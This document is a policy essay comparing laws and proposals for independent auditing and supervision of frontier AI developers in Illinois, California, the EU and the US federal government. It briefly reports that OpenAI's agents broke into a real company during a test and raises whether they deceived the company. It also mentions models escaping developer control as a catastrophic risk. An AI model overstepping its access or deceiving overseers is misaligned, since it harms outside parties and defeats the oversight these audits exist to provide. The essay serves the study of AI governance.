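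A government could give these arrangements legal force, for example by requiring large developers to admit an approved evaluator and forbidding them to dismiss one without giving the regulator a reason. Evaluators could then stay after writing a report the company dislikes, without becoming government employees.

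## Laws, proposals and expert opinion on outside review of AI developers

Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring outside review of AI developers by law. An act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York also regulate large developers but do not require an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's guide for clients (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Pritzker signed the act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind.

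### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) places its main duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, that carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or that escape the control of their developer or user.

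From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it manages the risks from models that only its own staff use. The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with these duties and with related rules on disclosure. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough power to do the job, which is worth checking given the low marks for governance in Stelling and colleagues' study.

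The act does not set a limit on acceptable risk, so a company can pass the audit by setting a very high threshold for danger and honestly reporting that its models fall below it. But a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. This would make a promise to halt a deployment more binding in Illinois than it is now, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Companies may change their frameworks at any time, provided they publish each important change and a justification for it within 30 days.

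The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine for a first violation would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to deter a company that expects to earn much more from a release, though a safety lawsuit might also put off its customers and investors.

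### A yearly audit and a continuous stream of models

The Illinois act does not tie the audit to a release. If a company releases a model the day after an audit ends, the model could be on sale for most of a year before an auditor reviews how the company assessed it. The company must publish a report before or at release that summarizes its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If none took part, the company can say so and still release the model.

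The act emphasizes published documents, but it also covers developers' internal use of their models. A large developer must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models its staff are using, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Officials might therefore learn about a dangerous model before any customer could buy it. They must keep the summary confidential, and the act gives them no power to halt the model's use.

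The closest thing to a power to stop a developer is a filing requirement. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has paid a fee and filed a statement naming its owners and contacts. The agency that receives the statement does not have to judge whether the model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The definition is narrow. No deaths or billion-dollar losses are known to have followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether that happened, and might not settle the question before the deadline.

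### Who picks the Illinois auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These restrictions are sensible, but pollution auditors in Gujarat also worked under formal safeguards, including a three-year limit on auditing the same plant, and many still reported false numbers. Illinois has no such limit, and it does not assign auditors at random or have anyone recheck their work.

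Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, so that they can find and fix problems early. This is good advice for a company that wants to comply, but a trial audit would also let a less scrupulous company find out how strict an auditor is before hiring them for the required one.

The act gives auditors stronger access rights than most of the contracts that evaluators have negotiated. They are entitled to everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require them to read sensitive material on its premises and may limit their notes and copies, which seems fair if the material would help a thief or a competitor.

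The public will see less. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it makes the redactions itself. It has to describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. Even the attorney general has no clear right to the full text, because the company may also redact the copy it shows to officials. (Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some.)

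The act also forbids retaliation against employees who report a serious danger, but only if they work on the risk of safety incidents. It covers reports to state and federal officials, the employee's superiors and colleagues with authority to investigate, but not reports to the auditor. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an employee might reasonably want that protection before answering an auditor's questions candidly, and a small amendment could add it.

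### California regulates the auditors

Two California laws dated 9 September 2026 are meant to ensure that people who offer to check AI systems are competent and independent. Neither law requires developers to hire them.

The first, SB 813, creates an official designation for "independent verification organisations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations apply, what they must prove and when they lose the designation. They can lose it for reasons including conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

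*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. The text explicitly states that no developer has to use a verifier before building or releasing a model.

A developer that volunteers for an audit gets a modest benefit. If someone sues over harm from its model, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as evidence but does not settle the case. This limit is sensible because, in the incentive model, a builder was willing to release at twice the chance of an accident when official approval shifted half of its losses onto others. Stronger protection from lawsuits would probably persuade more companies to volunteer, but it could also make them less careful.

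The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering from then on. Covered audits check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so the definition would probably exclude much of the embedded evaluators' work.

Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work. An organisation like Goodfire, which is helping OpenAI monitor and debug its training, could not later audit that monitoring. A firm also may not assign someone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the company in the matters under review. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor who hopes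 to be hired soon afterwards has much the same reason to be lenient as one who is already negotiating.

The auditor must give the company a signed report that lists any gaps in the access or evidence, but the law does not require anyone to publish it. An auditor who breaks the rules can be removed from the register after a warning and a chance to correct the problem, and members of the public can report misconduct. Licensed accountants can satisfy several of the rules by following their own profession's standards. This may bring large accounting firms into the market quickly, though experience auditing accounts is little help in judging the quality of a biological capabilities test.

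Illinois will require its first audits starting in 2028, up to a year before California has to open its register. So the first auditors will probably have more influence on what a normal AI audit looks like than California's later standards.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside review before release. Its AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can comply by following a code of practice or by another method if they can show that it works, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

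According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for "systemic" risks, which include help with weapons, loss of control, large cyberattacks and manipulation. The evaluators should get adequate access, such as to the model's chain of thought, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is far more access than customers get, and more than some outside testers have had.

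Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Outside evaluation that feeds into this report must therefore happen before release. The deadline depends on when the model goes on the market, so a company can use the model internally for months and still meet it.

One of the two exceptions to the duty to use outside evaluators applies if the company has made reasonable efforts and cannot find a suitable evaluator. This could happen often because few organisations can test these models, and a company could make it more likely by offering evaluators four days for testing and a restrictive contract. The AI Office would have to decide whether such an offer counted as a reasonable effort.

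The other exception covers a model that is about as safe as one whose safety is already established, so that a company doesn't have to repeat work after a small change. But the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lets a model serve as the reference partly because it was on the market before the code appeared. A long time on the market is some evidence of safety, but it can mislead. NASA came to accept foam strikes on the space shuttle because earlier flights had survived them, and then a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia.

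The code is stricter about independence than Illinois is. An "independent external" evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and must be free of its control when drawing conclusions. The definition doesn't specify when a fee becomes dependence. Presumably a large laboratory that earns 2% of its income from one developer would qualify, and a small non-profit that earns 60% from it would not, even if the non-profit's staff knew more about the danger.

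The code also sets a standard for tests, which should measure what they are meant to measure, predict how a model behaves outside the test, and give consistent results when repeated. Companies can meet the last requirement by having third parties reproduce their results, similar to the rechecks that helped keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

Europe differs most from the American states in enforcement. The European Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026. A recall comes after release and cannot retrieve published weights, but it lets the Commission withdraw a model from sale. SB 315 gives no Illinois official that power.

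| | What it requires | Must outside review come before release? | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit from 2028 | No | No |
| California SB 813 | Nothing of developers; the state designates verifiers | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of auditors from 2029 | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation by companies that sign, with two exceptions | In effect, yes | The evaluators cannot; the Commission can recall a model afterwards |
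| White House accord | Nothing enforceable | No | No |

The White House accord is the weakest of the five. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press and other press reports, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It may still be useful as a public promise that employees and journalists can hold the companies to. If Congress passed a binding law, companies in Illinois might be able to follow it instead of SB 315, which allows this if the federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports.

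### Six questions about a compliance review

The Illinois audit is a compulsory form of what researchers call a third-party compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divides the design of these reviews into six questions and suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer to each. A company could, for example, choose the comprehensive answer on what the reviewer sees and the minimalist answer on what the company publishes.

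The questions are a convenient way to see what Illinois has settled.

| Question | Answer in Illinois |
|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A competent third party that the developer chooses |
| What may the reviewer use? | Everything reasonably necessary |
| How does the reviewer assess compliance? | By generally accepted auditing standards |
| What do outsiders learn? | A summary and a redacted report |
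| How do the findings affect development and release? | The reviewer recommends improvements; the developer need not adopt them |
| When does it happen? | Every year |

Two of these answers need more work. Generally accepted standards exist for company accounts, but people still disagree about what an AI auditor should check. A finding in March that the company skipped a safety test does not automatically affect the model it plans to launch in April. The attorney general might sue, but the lawsuit could easily last longer than the model is in use.

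According to the paper, compliance reviews should make companies more likely to follow their frameworks and should reassure people inside and outside the companies. The paper also lists drawbacks, namely expense, damage to the company's reputation and the risk of leaks, which borrowing practices from other industries could partly reduce. Damage to reputation is not always worth avoiding, however, since reviews work partly by making a company lose some of its reputation when an auditor finds that it broke its promises.

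### How sure is the auditor?

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to show how much evidence supports an auditor's conclusion. A reader who sees only "substantially complied" cannot tell whether the auditor searched the company's systems or relied on what its managers said.

The paper describes AAL-1 as the best of current practice in January 2026 and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and its conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, depends less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organisation. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

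At the two highest levels, the auditor assumes even less, and at AAL-4 can rule out deception by the company about anything important. Brundage and colleagues think neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and they want governments, donors and companies to fund the research that would make them feasible.

Suppose a company claims that its staff never use a new model before testing it for dangerous abilities. In a basic audit, the auditor might compare the dates in the company's test reports with the dates it gives for internal use. A more thorough auditor would search the computer logs for earlier use and ask engineers when they first tried the model. To rule out deception entirely, the auditor would have to know that the logs were complete and that no other copy of the model was running in an undisclosed data centre. FirstEnergy's false statements about Davis-Besse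 show why ruling out deception can matter, though most audits would be useful without it.

None of the American laws requires a particular level of assurance. An Illinois audit report has to describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor saw, so an expert could estimate the level if the report was not too heavily redacted. Requiring auditors to state the level would make it much easier for other readers to know.

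### The case for licensed private verifiers

A private verifier can hire faster than a government and pay salaries closer to those at AI companies. Verifiers could also specialise in fields such as biology or computer security, and they could change their methods within weeks when a new kind of model made the old ones useless. The state would decide who may call themselves a verifier, a smaller job that suits it better. SB 813 is a cautious version of this design. Brundage and colleagues argue for a similar market of for-profit and non-profit auditors, partly so that oversight does not depend entirely on government expertise.

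Verifiers would have a conflict of interest because they would compete for business from the companies they verify. State designation would remove incompetent and openly corrupt verifiers, but it would do less about those who are only slightly more lenient than their competitors, and certification did not keep auditors in Gujarat honest.

Supporters respond by proposing changes to how the market works. Brundage and colleagues say a trustworthy market needs standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and new ways of paying auditors. The Gujarat results support the measures on shopping and payment. California has adopted weaker versions of some of these measures. Its verifiers must manage conflicts of interest, but they can still take their fee from the company they assess.

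Companies also need a reason to hire a strict verifier when nobody requires them to. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could refuse to buy AI systems from developers that have not had an audit, and that insurers could insist on one before covering a company's AI risks. Either would motivate companies that don't fear a $1 million fine. An insurer has to pay out when an accident happens, so unlike the developer it has little to gain from a lenient audit. Insurance would be less useful against the worst accidents, because an insurer, like a developer, cannot pay out more than it has.

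(Some of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might do such audits. They did not all endorse every proposal in it.)

### An auditor of auditors

Another remedy for lenient verifiers is a body that checks their work. Brundage and colleagues recommend modelling one on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The new body would be a non-profit that writes the standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Because it would sit outside the civil service, it could act about as fast as the industry does.

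This would add someone with a reason to check whether the auditor did the work, which Illinois and Gujarat's old system both lacked. It would not need to repeat every audit, since rechecking a sample seems to have been enough in Gujarat.

Developers have most of the money, which is a concern because an industry that pays for its own oversight tends to get a say in how it works, as drug companies did when they paid the FDA fees in return for faster decisions. Government approval of the standards is meant to limit this influence, and compulsory fees would also help. Illinois already divides the cost of administering its act among the large developers, who cannot withhold the money after an unwelcome decision. The state could collect audit fees in the same way and choose the auditor itself, which would bring its system much closer to the one that worked in Gujarat.

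A second difficulty is that much of an AI audit, unlike a pollution reading, cannot be checked against a correct answer. The oversight body might therefore focus on paperwork, as FAA inspectors did when they kept finding minor errors in delegated work.

### Supervisors who can use their judgement

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a GovAI post by Wills, proposes giving government more of the review work, through supervisors modelled on bank examiners. A law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a given amount of computing power, unless they accepted supervision. The supervisors could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question employees at any level.

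The second half of his design gives supervisors discretion over how to respond when they find a problem. They could start with informal advice, and later require changes, delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence. The early work might be quite gentle. Supervisors would see how several companies handle the same danger and could pass the best methods on to the others.

Wills's main argument for supervision is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. A statute that named today's tests would soon be out of date, as METR's trouble measuring long time horizons shows. Supervisors could learn before they act. They would also find out about abilities a company had not announced and see how it was using its own models. Of the designs discussed here, only this one includes both the right to look inside a company before a release and the authority to delay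 that release.

He acknowledges several drawbacks. Broad discretion can become arbitrary, and a company may not know what it has to do to satisfy its supervisor. Some supervisors would be too strict and hold back useful products. Others might become too deferential, especially when the companies they oversee could offer them much higher salaries. The agency might also take on so much that it neglected the most serious risks, and its files would attract hackers.

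Wills thinks careful design and good hiring can limit these problems. A government could offer people work in the public interest and real decisions to make, even if it could not match industry pay. That may be enough, because few supervisors would be needed. Five AI developers would need 75 to 100 supervisors if each had 15 to 20, the number the Federal Reserve used for each of the largest banks. Their salaries would be a small expense for a national government, but it would be difficult to find 100 people who understand these systems and don't already work for a developer.

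Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had found many of the bank's weaknesses and could have forced it to act, but they were slow to escalate. This suggests that getting supervisors to act in time is a harder problem than any shortage of staff. Wills relies on supervisors to choose the right moment, often while the company is popular, profitable and racing a rival. A deadline for responding to serious warnings would remove some of their discretion but make the power to delay a release more credible.

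Wills calls many of the gravest AI risks speculative, so he argues for watching closely before imposing rigid rules. That description fits cyberattacks less well since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. The break-in started during a test that no customer could have seen, which supports his case for letting supervisors look inside companies.

### Which should come first

A country could combine these designs by starting with government examiners and later handing some of their work to private auditors. The examiners would spend a few years inside the companies learning which records are reliable and which tests are predictive, and could then turn those lessons into standards for private auditors. Tasks with clear answers, such as confirming that a company tested the version it released, could move to private auditors first. Government examiners would keep the judgements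 that nobody yet knows how to standardise.

This order has a practical advantage over starting with private firms, because a regulator that has never examined an AI company is poorly placed to judge which auditors are good at it. The FAA's experience of delegating to manufacturers' employees also supports this.

The objection to waiting for a government to build its own testing team is that it would take too long. An agency might need two or three years to obtain a budget, hire staff and get access to models, and leading companies now train several new models a year. METR and the British AI Security Institute already test models, and waiting would waste the expertise of their staff, who know the most about this work.

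The two can overlap, however. A government could immediately license a few existing evaluators to examine the most urgent dangers, and place its own new staff with them. Officials would learn faster, and the evaluators would gain a legal right of access that no company could end after a bad report. Each evaluator's first licence should be short, because the officials who grant it will not yet know how to judge the work.

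Under the Illinois act, private auditors will begin reviewing AI developers in 2028. The state agency that receives their redacted reports will have no examiners of its own inside the companies. From January 2029, the agency must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised information about safety incidents and any changes it recommends to the law. When the first report is due, the agency will have seen at most one round of audits. It could use that report to request the next round of audit reports in full and someone qualified to review them.
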